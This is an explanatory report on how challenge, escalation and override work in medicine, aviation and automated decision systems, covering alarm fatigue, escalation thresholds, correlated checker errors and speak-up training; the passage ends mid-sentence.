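# Challenge, escalation and override mechanisms for automated decisions in high-stakes work

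## What challenge, escalation and override mean, and how a check is measured

Challenge, escalation and override let people and machines stop a decision before it does harm. Hospitals, cockpits and trading floors have long relied on them, as when a junior pilot questions a captain, a nurse calls an emergency team or a computer blocks an order. Software now makes some of these decisions, checks others, and in some settings prompts a person to take over. Designers of such systems have to decide who may object to whom, and who has the final say when they disagree.

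Suppose a doctor means to order 1 milligram of a drug for a child but types 10. The nurse preparing the dose thinks it looks too large and asks the doctor whether it is right. This is a *challenge*, an objection to a decision, raised with the person or system making it. The doctor says the dose stands, so the nurse phones the pharmacist. This is an *escalation*, which passes a decision or concern to someone with more authority, skill or information. The pharmacist cancels the order and enters 1 milligram. This is an *override*, which replaces a decision with another action.

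People can override a warning or a block as well as a decision. If the prescribing software had flagged the dose and the doctor had dismissed the warning, that would also have been an override, and a bad one. A warning that the user can dismiss is a *soft stop*, and a block that the user cannot pass alone, or cannot pass at all, is a *hard stop*.

Researchers who study accidents have terms for what happened between the nurse and the doctor. *Speaking up*, or *safety voice*, means telling others about a perceived hazard to prevent harm. *Safety listening* is how the people who hear the concern respond. *Walking the Plank*, a paper on how to study speaking up by experiment, distinguishes people who stay silent despite having a concern from those who are silent because they have none. The two look the same from outside, so a count of how often people speak up means little unless the researcher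 also knows who had noticed the hazard.

### Five questions for any check

A cockpit and a prescribing system have little in common on the surface. Five questions make them comparable:

- Who or what raises the concern?
- What triggers it?
- Who must respond?
- What happens if nobody does?
- What did anyone measure?

In the invented case, the nurse raises the concern, and the trigger is a dose that looks wrong to an experienced nurse. The doctor must respond first, then the pharmacist. The *default action* is what happens when someone raises a concern and nobody answers in time. If the pharmacist had not answered the phone, the nurse would have had to either give the dose or hold it, and a hospital could make either one the rule. No default is safe in every case, because holding the dose protects a child from an overdose but endangers a child who needs the drug within minutes.

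*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a work on operating AI systems that write software, has a similar list. It recommends that every flag identify the owner of the decision, the outcome at stake, the evidence, the options, the work on hold and the event that restarts it. It warns that if nobody can name an owner, "escalation cannot end in an accountable verdict."

### What an alarm is worth

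Three numbers measure how well a check distinguishes wrong decisions from right ones. *Sensitivity* is the share of wrong decisions that the check flags. *Specificity* is the share of right decisions that it leaves alone. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged decisions that are wrong. This last measure matters most to the person who has to respond to the flags, and it depends heavily on how common wrong decisions are among those checked.

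Take 10,000 decisions of which 1% are wrong, and a check with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Decision wrong | Decision right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check raises an alarm | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Check stays silent | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The check catches 90 of the 100 errors, but it also raises 990 false alarms because it wrongly flags a tenth of the much larger group of correct decisions. Only about 8% of its 1,080 alarms are real, so somebody must look into 12 alarms, on average, to find one error. Raising the sensitivity to 99% increases the share of real alarms only to 9%, while raising the specificity to 99% increases it to 48%. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, a paper on hospital scores that predict a patient's decline, therefore argues that evaluators should report the predictive value, or the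 number of alarms per real case, alongside sensitivity.

Alarm figures from intensive care are close to the invented ones. *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* describes a study of 2,942 alarms over 298 monitored hours, in which 86% were false, 6% were true but clinically irrelevant, and 8% were both true and important. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 461 intensive-care patients. Nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 of the alarms about heart rhythm, and 88.8% were false, according to *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit*. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise* reports that accuracy in the same data ranged from 3.3% for one type of slow heartbeat to 68.7% for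 ventricular fibrillation. A nurse who learns to discount alarms in general may also discount those for ventricular fibrillation, which kills within minutes.

This is *alert fatigue*, declining attention to warnings after many that were false or unimportant. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 publications on the subject and describes a "crying wolf" effect, in which false alarms reduce trust until staff disregard a genuine one. Dismissing every alarm in the table unread is tempting because it would be right eleven times out of twelve, but it would also let through all 90 errors that the check had caught.

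It is not entirely clear how alert fatigue develops. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined more than a million software reminders shown to 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. For each additional reminder per visit, a clinician's likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower. Repeats of the same reminder for the same patient were also associated with lower acceptance. But acceptance of six newly launched reminders did not decline steadily over the following months. This evidence suggests that fatigue comes from the number of reminders and their repetition rather than from the passage of time alone, though the study was observational and clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways.

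An obvious remedy is to raise fewer alarms, but the system then misses more cases. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated a warning system for patients in cancer treatment. Nausea got worse after 9.2% of treatments. When alarms were limited to the riskiest tenth of treatments, 28.5% of the alarms were right, three times the base rate, but the system caught only 34.5% of the cases. Hospital managers tend to dislike that trade-off. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, people who govern alerts said that quality and safety leaders feared a missing alert more than a superfluous one. The clinicians who received the alerts described overriding most of what they saw, whether or not it was appropriate.

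People can also trust a machine too much. *Automation bias* is accepting a machine's output without the scrutiny that would have exposed its error, and experimenters have measured it in doctors. The table shows how a sensible person might develop this bias. When the check raises no flag, the decision is wrong only 10 times in 8,920. Someone who relies on the absence of a flag is therefore almost always right, and so is poorly prepared for the 10 errors.

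### When a system should hand a decision over

A system can check its own decisions as well as someone else's. It should hand a decision over when its probability of being right falls below an *escalation threshold*. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives such a threshold from costs alone, then tests eight language models against it.

Let *p* be the probability that the system's decision is right, *E* the cost of an error and *R* the cost of a reviewer's time, with *E* larger than *R*. Acting costs nothing if the system is right and *E* if it is wrong, so on average it costs (1 − *p*) × *E*. Escalating costs *R* every time. The system should therefore escalate when *R* is smaller than (1 − *p*) × *E*, which rearranges to:

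*p* < 1 − *R*/*E*

If the loss from an error is four times the loss from a review, the confidence threshold for acting without review is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. At 80% confidence, the expected loss from acting is 0.8 times the loss from a review, so the system should act. At 70%, it is 1.2 times, so the system should send the case for review. If an error is a hundred times as bad as a review, the threshold is 99%.

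*Removable Defects* (2026) traces the idea to the "reject option" that Chow set out in 1957 and 1970. It argues that the threshold is an economic quantity, and that a system is badly built if nobody can adjust its threshold as the stakes change. A threshold that suits a hotel booking, for example, will not suit a drug order.

All of this assumes that the system estimates its own *p* accurately. *Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a system overstates its chance of being right by 20 percentage points, it reports 90% when it is right 70% of the time. A threshold of 75% then works as a threshold of 55%, and the system acts on many cases that it should have sent to a reviewer. An underconfident system wastes reviewers' time instead. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected loss grows with the size of the bias in either direction.

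Their model also takes the reviewer to be always right. The next step is an extension of it, and does not appear in their paper. Let the reviewer be right only with probability *q*, and let an error cost the same whoever makes it. Escalating now costs the review plus the reviewer's own expected errors, *R* + (1 − *q*) × *E*. Setting that against (1 − *p*) × *E* gives:

*p* < *q* − *R*/*E*

With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time and the same four-to-one costs, the threshold drops from 75% to 65%. The system should decide more cases without review when the reviewer is less accurate. In a yes-or-no decision, a calibrated system's *p* never falls below 50%, because the system would switch to the opposite answer if it did. At four-to-one costs, a reviewer who is right less than 75% of the time puts the threshold below 50%, so the system should never ask for review.

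The algebra is simple, and similar results are already in print. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) treats the expert as fallible and allows for a cost on each query. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove a general rule for two classifiers in sequence, which is to hand over when the second one's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of asking. This is the inequality above if the cost of asking is expressed as a fraction of the cost of an error.

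Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, account for the reviewer's accuracy and allow the two kinds of error to carry different weights. Their system predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough on a given day to harm salmon. In their illustrative scenario, a missed warm day counts as much as a hundred reviews and a false alarm as much as three. The system therefore needs two thresholds. With a perfect reviewer, it should hand over a "safe" prediction once the chance of error passes 1%, and a "too warm" prediction only once it passes 33%.

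They also show that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the system *on the cases that reach the reviewer*. A reviewer with a good overall record may not be, because cases that are hard for the system may also be hard for people, which would make *q* lower on those cases. Jitkrittum and colleagues similarly conclude that a simple cut-off on the system's own confidence is the best policy if the reviewer errs at the same rate on every case, but can go badly wrong if the reviewer is a specialist, strong on some cases and weak on others.

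The value of *q* also changes during a working day. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) object that existing methods treat the human expert's accuracy as constant. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when a typical load was 50. In their simulations, a reviewer's accuracy rises briefly during a warm-up period, then falls with each further case. If real reviewers follow this pattern, each escalation slightly reduces the value of the next, and the threshold should fall as the day's load grows.

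### Why a second check may add little

How much a second check helps depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. If two checks each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%, because the second catches nine-tenths of the errors that escape the first. Independent here means that an error that has escaped the first check is no more likely than any other to escape the second. If both checks miss exactly the same errors, the pair still misses 10%.

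Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for everything in between. If the checks miss shares *a* and *b* of errors, and their misses have correlation *r*, the share that both miss is:

*ab* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

With both at 10%, this comes to 1% plus 9% times *r*. A correlation of 0.25, which most people would call weak, makes it about 3%, three times the figure for independent checks. The researchers measured roughly that correlation when pairs of language models gave written verdicts on the same factual claims. Choosing models from different families is a popular precaution, but it helped little. When the researchers used one method to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, mixing families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted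 only from 9.8% to 8.9%. A second method showed no gain.

Adding more checkers also helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Using better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar errors.

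Human checkers are not naturally independent either. Many hospitals require two nurses to verify a child's medicine. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports a study in which observers followed 298 nurses in a paediatric hospital. Of 3,563 doses that required a double-check, 36 received an independent one. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for instance by reading out the answer the second was supposed to work out. The error rate was not significantly lower for doses that received the mandatory double-check than for doses that did not, and each check took 6.4 minutes. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it. Perhaps nurses are more attentive when they choose to check, though an observational study cannot rule out other explanations.

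*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that did find a benefit, with 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses when two people checked and 2.98 when one did. A second check that independently caught 90% of the errors the first check missed would have cut the rate to about 0.3.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, point to some reasons for the shortfall. Each nurse may rely on the other, a junior may hesitate to question what a senior has prepared, and checking can become routine. The 10% miss rate in the example may be too low. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which researchers planted mistakes for hospital staff to find, only 55% of participants noticed that a drug had the wrong strength or form.

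### Four levels of evidence

A claim that a check "works" can mean that somebody raised a concern, that the recipient heeded it, that the decision improved, or that harm decreased. Each is harder to show than the one before, and achieving one does not guarantee the next.

The nurse in the opening example raised a concern and the doctor did not heed it. A study that only counted challenges would have counted this exchange as a success. To find out whether people heed concerns, researchers have to examine the replies. *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* offers a method for this, which its developers tried on transcripts of flight crews talking during safety incidents.

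Acting on a concern doesn't always improve the decision, because the concern may be mistaken. If doctors changed the order at every alarm in the table above, they could correct up to 90 errors but would also change 990 sound orders. A high rate of accepted alerts can therefore be a bad sign.

Double-checking can do well at one level and show little benefit at another. In the paediatric hospital, nurses did some form of double-check on more than nine in ten of the doses that required one, but the policy had no clear effect on errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the wider literature. Only one high-quality study had found fewer errors with a double-check, and none had found a difference in harm to patients.

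That last result is weaker than it sounds, because most errors injure nobody and a real reduction in harm is easy to miss. If one dosing error in a hundred injures a patient, a study that records a thousand errors will include about ten injuries, and a drop from ten to seven could easily be chance.

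## Junior pilots challenging captains

Cockpit voice recorders preserve what crews say, so aviation has better records than most fields of who raised a concern before an accident and how the person in charge responded. Airlines have also spent decades training junior pilots to speak up, in large part because of one flight.

On 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 was approaching Portland, Oregon, with 189 people aboard. Its landing gear dropped with a loud thump, and the cockpit lights did not confirm that all of it had locked. The captain circled at 5,000 feet while the crew checked the gear and prepared the cabin for a rough landing. According to the US accident investigators' report, the NTSB's *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), the aircraft began circling with about 13,300 pounds of fuel and burned 220 pounds a minute, so it could stay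 up for about an hour.

The first officer and the flight engineer both raised the fuel with the captain. The first officer asked how much was left and was told there were 5,000 pounds, enough for about 23 minutes. When the captain wanted landing figures based on another 15 minutes in the air, the flight engineer objected that this would "really run us low on fuel here." The captain had him tell the company that they would land with about 4,000 pounds, and later sent him to check on the cabin. When he returned, he reported that they had about 3,000 pounds "and that's it." The airport was then five nautical miles away. The captain said "Okay" and turned to what they should do if the gear collapsed on touchdown. The aircraft flew away from the airport again, and when the first officer said that they were about to lose an engine, the captain twice asked why. The aircraft crashed in a Portland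 suburb, killing ten people.

The NTSB mainly blamed the captain, who had not properly monitored the fuel or responded to his crew's remarks about it. It also faulted the other two crew members, who had either not grasped how critical the fuel was or not gotten their concern across. The engineer had told the captain how much fuel was left but never how many minutes it would last. United's manual already required crew members to advise the captain at once of any departure from safe practice, so a duty to speak up was evidently not enough. The investigators recommended assertiveness training for all airline crews.

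United started the industry's first programme of *crew resource management* in 1980, according to Code7700, a website by a pilot who later took the course. The training covers how a crew shares information, divides work and reaches decisions. US regulations require airlines to give it to pilots and flight attendants, according to guidance from the regulator, the FAA (*Crew Resource Management Training*, 2004). Hospitals later adapted it for surgical teams.

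### From a hint to taking the controls

The training gives a junior pilot a series of steps, each harder to overlook than the last. Wordings vary, but the table shows the general pattern, using an invented example of an aircraft flying too slowly on its approach. To "go around" is to break off a landing and climb away to try again.

| Step | Invented case: too slow on approach | United 173 |
|---|---|---|
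| Hint | "Speed's coming back a bit." | The first officer asks how much fuel is left |
| Direct statement | "We're 15 knots slow. Add power." | The engineer says that 15 more minutes will run them low |
| Repeated challenge | "Captain, we're still 15 knots slow. Go around." | The engineer reports a lower figure but asks for nothing |
| Taking control | "I have control." The junior adds power and climbs. | Nobody does this |

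The *two-challenge rule* settles when a junior should take the last step:

1. The pilot who is monitoring sees that something is wrong and says so.
2. If the pilot flying does not respond, the monitoring pilot challenges again.
3. If the second challenge gets no response either, the monitoring pilot takes the controls.

CFI Notebook's *Crew Resource Management*, a guide for flight instructors, advises taking the controls if the pilot does not respond to two demands. The captain's silence therefore gives control to the junior pilot, whereas in most workplaces an objection lapses if the boss ignores it.

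An older and weaker "two-communication rule," discussed by the Flight Safety Foundation (1988), required the monitoring pilot only to "be prepared to assume command." The article noted that a pilot could satisfy this by asking more questions or going through the motions of taking over. It also argued that the second communication should never be necessary, because the rule was meant to get the crew talking again after the first.

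As CFI Notebook words it, the rule applies when a captain does not respond, so it does not clearly cover a captain who answers and says no. Before a Continental Airlines DC-9 crashed in Houston in 1996, the first officer asked to go around, the captain refused, and the first officer let the matter drop. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that investigators later called on the regulator to make airlines promise pilots "no negative repercussions" for appropriate questioning.

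The two-challenge rule also works best when both pilots can see that the aircraft has strayed from an agreed limit. A committee advising the FAA recommended that airlines define such limits and the conditions for taking over, and gave the rule as an example. But it confined its advice to the aircraft's flight path and the systems that control it. Flying's *The Human Factor* likewise recommends the rule for unstable approaches, which a pilot may be tempted to continue in the hope that they will improve. United 173 was flying where its captain intended, but his plan was wrong, and no instrument showed a deviation from a safe plan.

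Even when the rule clearly applies, a pilot may hesitate to use it. *My Aircraft!* (2026), an article from the aviation insurer Global Aerospace, observes that flight instructors take the controls from students early and often. Experienced professionals find it much harder to take the controls from each other, because they depend on mutual trust and respect.

### What crews said before 172 accidents

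*Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) uses transcripts of cockpit recordings to test whether accidents happen mainly because junior crew members keep quiet. The transcripts come from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, which involved airlines from 42 countries and killed 11,001 people. The main analysis covered 14,128 conversational turns by captains, first officers and flight engineers. A turn is everything one person says before someone else speaks.

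Research assistants marked a turn as safety voice if the speaker pointed out a possible danger or expressed concern. Routine checklist calls did not count. The assistants then read the next three turns and scored the response:

- 2 for immediate action
- 1 for verbal agreement
- 0 for no response
- −1 for disagreement or another negative reply

The average of these scores measured how well the crew had listened. When tested on two randomly chosen transcripts, coders agreed reasonably well on what counted as voice, though that is a small sample.

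At least one crew member spoke up in all but two of the accidents. In one of those two, Air India 182, a bomb destroyed the plane. On average, crew members raised a concern in 14% of the turns in a transcript.

Earlier research suggested that people voice only about 44% of their safety concerns, and Noort and colleagues conclude that crews in real danger speak up far more often. The comparison is shaky because the 44% is a share of concerns, while the new figure is a share of accidents. A crew member who had ten worries and mentioned one would count as having spoken up. The transcript would not show the other nine, and Noort and colleagues caution that they cannot measure silence.

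Crews also listened better than the stereotype of the captain who ignores others suggests, although they listened less well to juniors than to captains. The average response scored 0.89, close to verbal agreement. The coders found only effective listening in 82 accidents and repeated poor listening in 33.

Crews sometimes crashed even when they listened to each other. Before one military crash that killed 24 people, the co-pilot remarked on the number of birds and the captain agreed, but the crew had no time to avoid them. On SAS 751, the engines had taken in ice, and the crew recognised the trouble but could not fix it. Kalitta 808 was more typical. The flight engineer warned twice that the aircraft was losing speed, but the others were looking for a strobe light on the ground and did not respond, and the aircraft stalled and crashed.

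The scores need careful reading. One of the paper's examples of "immediate action", the top score, comes from United 173. The first officer says "We can't make anything" and the captain tells him to declare a mayday, but by then the fuel had run out. The scale also gives a captain a higher score for ignoring a concern than for disagreeing with it, even if the captain has a good reason to disagree.

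When listening was poor, crews raised fewer concerns and their aircraft suffered more damage. Both links are weak. Listening accounted for about 4% of the variation in speaking up and 5% of the variation in damage. The researchers believe that poor listening discouraged people from trying again. This is plausible and fits laboratory findings, but the analysis compared whole transcripts, so it cannot show whether the poor listening came first. A sudden emergency might leave a crew less time to raise concerns and to answer them.

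The results on training are mixed. After crew resource management training began to spread in about 1981, listening improved, but concerns made up a smaller share of the conversation, not the larger share that Noort and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that juniors who were listened to no longer had to repeat themselves, or that training prevented the accidents in which its effect would have been clearest. These changes are hard to attribute to training, because airlines adopted it at different times and cockpits changed in other ways over the same decades, notably as flight engineers gradually disappeared. A separate industry study of 18 loss-of-control accidents and incidents, summarised in SKYbrary's *SE199* (2022), found that crew resource management had been ineffective in many of them.

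The changes since 1981 appeared mainly at airlines from countries with low *power distance*, where people are less willing to accept inequalities of power. Noort and colleagues used a published index of power distance by country and found that when a country scored 50 points higher, about half the scale, the odds of a junior pilot speaking up were about a third lower. Captains spoke up more in high-scoring countries. The researchers had also expected captains there to listen less well, but found almost no relationship between the score and listening. A national score is a crude guide to a particular cockpit, since the pilots may not come from the airline's home country.

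### The flights that landed safely

All 172 recordings in the study came from flights that ended in an accident. Flights where a challenge worked probably landed safely, so the study would not include them.

Suppose 10,000 flights meet a serious hazard and somebody speaks up on 9,990 of them. Suppose also that speaking up saves nine flights in ten and silence saves none. Then 999 flights crash after somebody spoke up and 10 crash after nobody did, so 99% of the accident recordings contain a concern. If speaking up saved no flights, the figure would be 99.9%. The real figure, 170 out of 172 or 98.8%, shows that speaking up does not prevent every accident, but it can't show how many accidents speaking up prevents.

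Noort and colleagues acknowledge the problem. To solve it, they would need recordings of close calls and normal flights, but airlines restrict access to these for commercial and legal reasons.

### When good listening means saying no

Later work by members of the same group partly addresses this by including near misses and replacing the scale that penalised disagreement. *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool*, or EARS, sorts responses into six behaviours. The replies below are invented responses to a first officer who has just said that fuel is low and the aircraft should land now.

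| Type of response | Behaviour | Captain's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Implementing | "Agreed. Turning for the airport." |
| Action | Declining | "Both gauges show 50 minutes' worth. We'll finish the checklist first." |
| Sensemaking | Questioning | "How many minutes do we have?" |
| Sensemaking | Elaborating | "And the headwind will cost us more." |
| Non-engagement | Dismissing | "Stop worrying about the fuel." |
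| Non-engagement | Token listening | "Okay." The captain keeps circling. |

The first four responses count as engagement, including the refusal. Under EARS, a captain listens well by addressing the substance of a concern, even when rejecting a mistaken one. Token listening means agreeing with a concern but doing nothing about it. The captain of United 173 seems to have done this when he answered "Okay" after being told that 3,000 pounds of fuel remained.

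EARS also records what happens after a poor response. The person who raised the concern may *escalate* it by repeating it more urgently, or somebody else may *amplify* it. The crew of Air Canada 759 had mistakenly lined up to land on a taxiway where four aircraft were waiting, and told the controller they could see lights on the runway. The controller correctly replied that the runway was clear, but this did not alert the crew to their mistake. Then a pilot in another aircraft called out that the flight was heading for the taxiway, and the controller ordered it to abort the landing. A study confined to accidents would have missed this successful challenge.

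Three coders applied EARS to 110 new transcripts and agreed well, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A fourth, new to the project, coded 50 of the same transcripts with similar results. But the coders differed noticeably in how often they used three labels: declining, dismissing and token listening. These labels were also rare, with fewer than 100 instances each. This is a weakness because researchers need them to tell a sound refusal from a bad one.

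*Safety listening in high-risk situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025), based on a close reading of 45 transcripts, proposes that listening prevents harm because engaging with a concern lets the crew rebuild an accurate, shared picture of the danger. Pandolfo's doctoral thesis, *Safety listening* (2025), tested the idea on 412 incidents using EARS. Better listening was associated with recovery of that shared picture after it had broken down, and recovery was associated with less severe outcomes.

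This is better evidence than the accident transcripts alone could give, but the coding method limits what it can prove. During the development of EARS, coders sometimes had to know about the accident itself to recognise token listening. In such cases the outcome influenced the label, so the coding itself may have created some of the link between bad listening and bad outcomes. The development work also counted only concerns relevant to what investigators later identified as the cause, which excluded most concerns that were mistaken or irrelevant. Data of this kind therefore can't show how often a junior pilot's challenge is right (its positive predictive value), which a captain would need to know to decide how far to defer to one.

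### One pilot awake

A junior pilot can't challenge a captain who is flying alone. European rules require two pilots on all commercial jets, but manufacturers have proposed letting one of them sleep during part of the cruise on long flights while the other flies alone. These solo periods would last two hours or more, and airlines could use fewer pilots on long-haul routes. Automation would do some of the second pilot's work, such as flying manoeuvres to avoid a collision.

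The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether having one pilot fly while the other rests could be as safe as having both awake. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined the crew's tasks scenario by scenario and concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated." One of the main obstacles was the loss of cross-checking. They expect a computer could check some predictable tasks, but they found no technology or procedure that could replace a colleague's check on every decision. In one simulator session, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion during a medical emergency. The error was discovered only when the second pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together.

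A second pilot also notices when the first one is unwell. In a 1971 simulation cited by Rutten and colleagues, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation. No sensor system that Rutten and colleagues examined could match the range of signs a person notices, from illogical inputs to a change in skin colour. Cabin crew could check the cockpit every 15 minutes, but they might come too late, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

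Waking the other pilot does not solve the problem immediately, because grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. In simulator tests, however, crews handled an engine fire no worse after an interrupted solo period than in normal operations, although few crews took part and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

The study did not quantify any extra accidents that solo cruising might cause. It required the proposal's supporters to prove their case, and manufacturers had not given the researchers details of several systems for supporting the lone pilot. Better equipment could therefore change its conclusion.

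EASA has paused its research on single-pilot operations, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). The agency accepted that cockpit technology needs further development before it explores the idea again, and it intends to test new systems with two pilots at the controls first. It had already moved its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025). EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) 2026* adds three strategic priorities, none of them about crew size.

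EASA has not ruled out that a "Smart Cockpit" that monitors a pilot's alertness and reduces workload could one day allow new ways of operating. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, whose members' jobs are at stake, told the UN's aviation body that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety.

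## Training surgical teams to speak up

More people can challenge a decision in an operating theatre than in a cockpit. An anaesthetist keeps the patient asleep and breathing, a scrub technician passes instruments, and a circulating nurse fetches supplies from outside the sterile area. Any of them may notice a mistake that the surgeon has missed. Hospitals teach them scripts that began in aviation, such as the two-challenge rule. Hospitals also teach CUS, in which the speaker says first that they are concerned, then that they are uncomfortable, and finally that this is a safety issue.

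Staff who notice a problem still have reasons to say nothing. The surgeon usually outranks them and knows more about the operation, so a nurse who disagrees may well be wrong. *Development and Evaluation of a "Speak-Up" Program for Patient Safety* lists fear of retaliation, fear of looking incompetent and a belief that speaking up will change nothing. That belief can be well founded, since *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* (Lainidi, Kheddache Jendeby and colleagues, 2023) reports that inquiries into failures of care have shown that organisations often did nothing about staff concerns until disaster struck. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* (Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen, 2014) treats the perceived safety of speaking up and its perceived usefulness as separate influences. Even if a hospital convinces a nurse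 that nobody will punish her, she may still keep quiet if her last warning changed nothing.

### Planting an error

Researchers usually study silence in surgical teams by running a simulation in which a senior doctor deliberately makes a scripted error. They can't wait for real mistakes or ask surgeons to make them on patients. Cameras record who objects, how directly, and after how many seconds. Because every participant faces the same hazard, the researchers can also count the people who say nothing, which is hard to do from the recordings of a crash.

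Anyone measuring whether people speak up has to decide how firm an objection must be to count. In *A multi-institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up* (2024), which tested student respiratory therapists in Alberta, students succeeded only if they explicitly challenged the doctor three times. Hints, which are common in hospitals, did not count. *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm* describes 13 runs of a simulation in which an obstetrician secretly followed a script containing five errors of judgement or lapses in professionalism. Junior members of the team objected mostly in indirect ways. Hints are easy to miss, as the crew of United 173 found, but a strict count would treat them as failures even when the patient is awake and listening, and a hint may be a sensible choice.

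### Teaching the speaker

Raemer and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, tested 71 fully qualified anaesthetists from five Boston institutions who were attending a compulsory crisis-management course. They randomly assigned 35 of the anaesthetists to a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before the test and 36 to the same workshop afterwards. The workshop explained why speaking up matters, taught conversational techniques and a script, and included role-play. The second group had a resuscitation lesson before the test instead, according to the trial's registry entry, Mass General Brigham's *Improving Faculty's Ability to Speak Up to Others in the Operating Room*.

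The test was a simulated operation with three planted problems: the surgeon fell asleep, a nurse turned on a speakerphone when she shouldn't have, and a fellow anaesthetist ordered the wrong treatment for air in the patient's veins. The workshop made no significant difference to how the anaesthetists responded to any of them. With about 35 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but probably not a large one.

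In the discussion afterwards, the hurdles to speaking up that the anaesthetists mentioned most often were uncertainty about the issue, stereotypes of other people on the team, familiarity with the person, respect for experience, and the repercussions they expected. Familiarity was also among the five things that most often helped them speak up. A script gives people words to use, but it does little to help someone who isn't sure that anything is wrong.

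Similar teaching had worked better elsewhere. In *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) contrast Raemer's result with that of Pian-Smith and colleagues, who found that anaesthetists spoke up more after a workshop. But Pian-Smith's group had told participants that the simulation would let them practise speaking up, which may have affected how they behaved.

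The Alberta trial tested whether repeated practice would succeed where a single workshop had not. It recruited 52 second-year students at two colleges that taught CUS in class. About half the students also practised with a game-like computer simulation, which they could complete only by using CUS to persuade a doctor to treat a patient properly. About two weeks later, each student entered a scenario in which a senior anaesthetist was struggling, on a third attempt, to get a breathing tube into a patient whose condition was worsening. The anaesthetist ignored the student's first challenge and answered the second by saying that the anaesthetist was ultimately responsible for the outcome. Students had three minutes, and a third challenge ended the scenario.

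Among the students with usable results, 18 of the 23 who had practised on the computer (78%) made all three challenges, as did 19 of the other 27 (70%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The gap between the two colleges was much larger, with 19 of 20 students succeeding at one and 18 of 30 at the other. The researchers had not expected this, so they asked staff about it. They learned that an instructor at the first college had been coaching students to challenge authority since the start of their programme, and that nobody at the second college had that role. They now favour long-term mentoring over short courses. However, they call the coaching explanation anecdotal because they looked for it only after seeing the results, and the colleges may have differed in other ways.

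About six months after the computer exercise, 34 of the students returned for a subtler test. A doctor placing a line in a patient's artery broke sterile procedure three times, by wearing the wrong gloves, then putting the line down on a non-sterile pad, and finally dropping it in a rubbish bin and taking it out. Just over half of each group made the required challenges. Only five students identified the gloves as a breach, and 15 identified the bin.

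The videos suggested why. Some students, busy checking a ventilator, seemed to look straight at the doctor during a breach, yet could not recall it minutes later. Almost all of them understood why it was wrong once somebody described it. Lessons in assertiveness could not have helped these students, because they had no concern to voice.

### Changing the senior's manner

Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up*, varied how the surgeon treated juniors rather than how the juniors were trained. They used a keyhole surgery simulator to teach 55 medical students to burn tissue before cutting it. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon at a simulated removal of a fallopian tube. The surgeon encouraged 28 randomly chosen students with lines such as "Your opinion is important." The other 27 heard lines such as "Do what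 I say. Save questions for next time."

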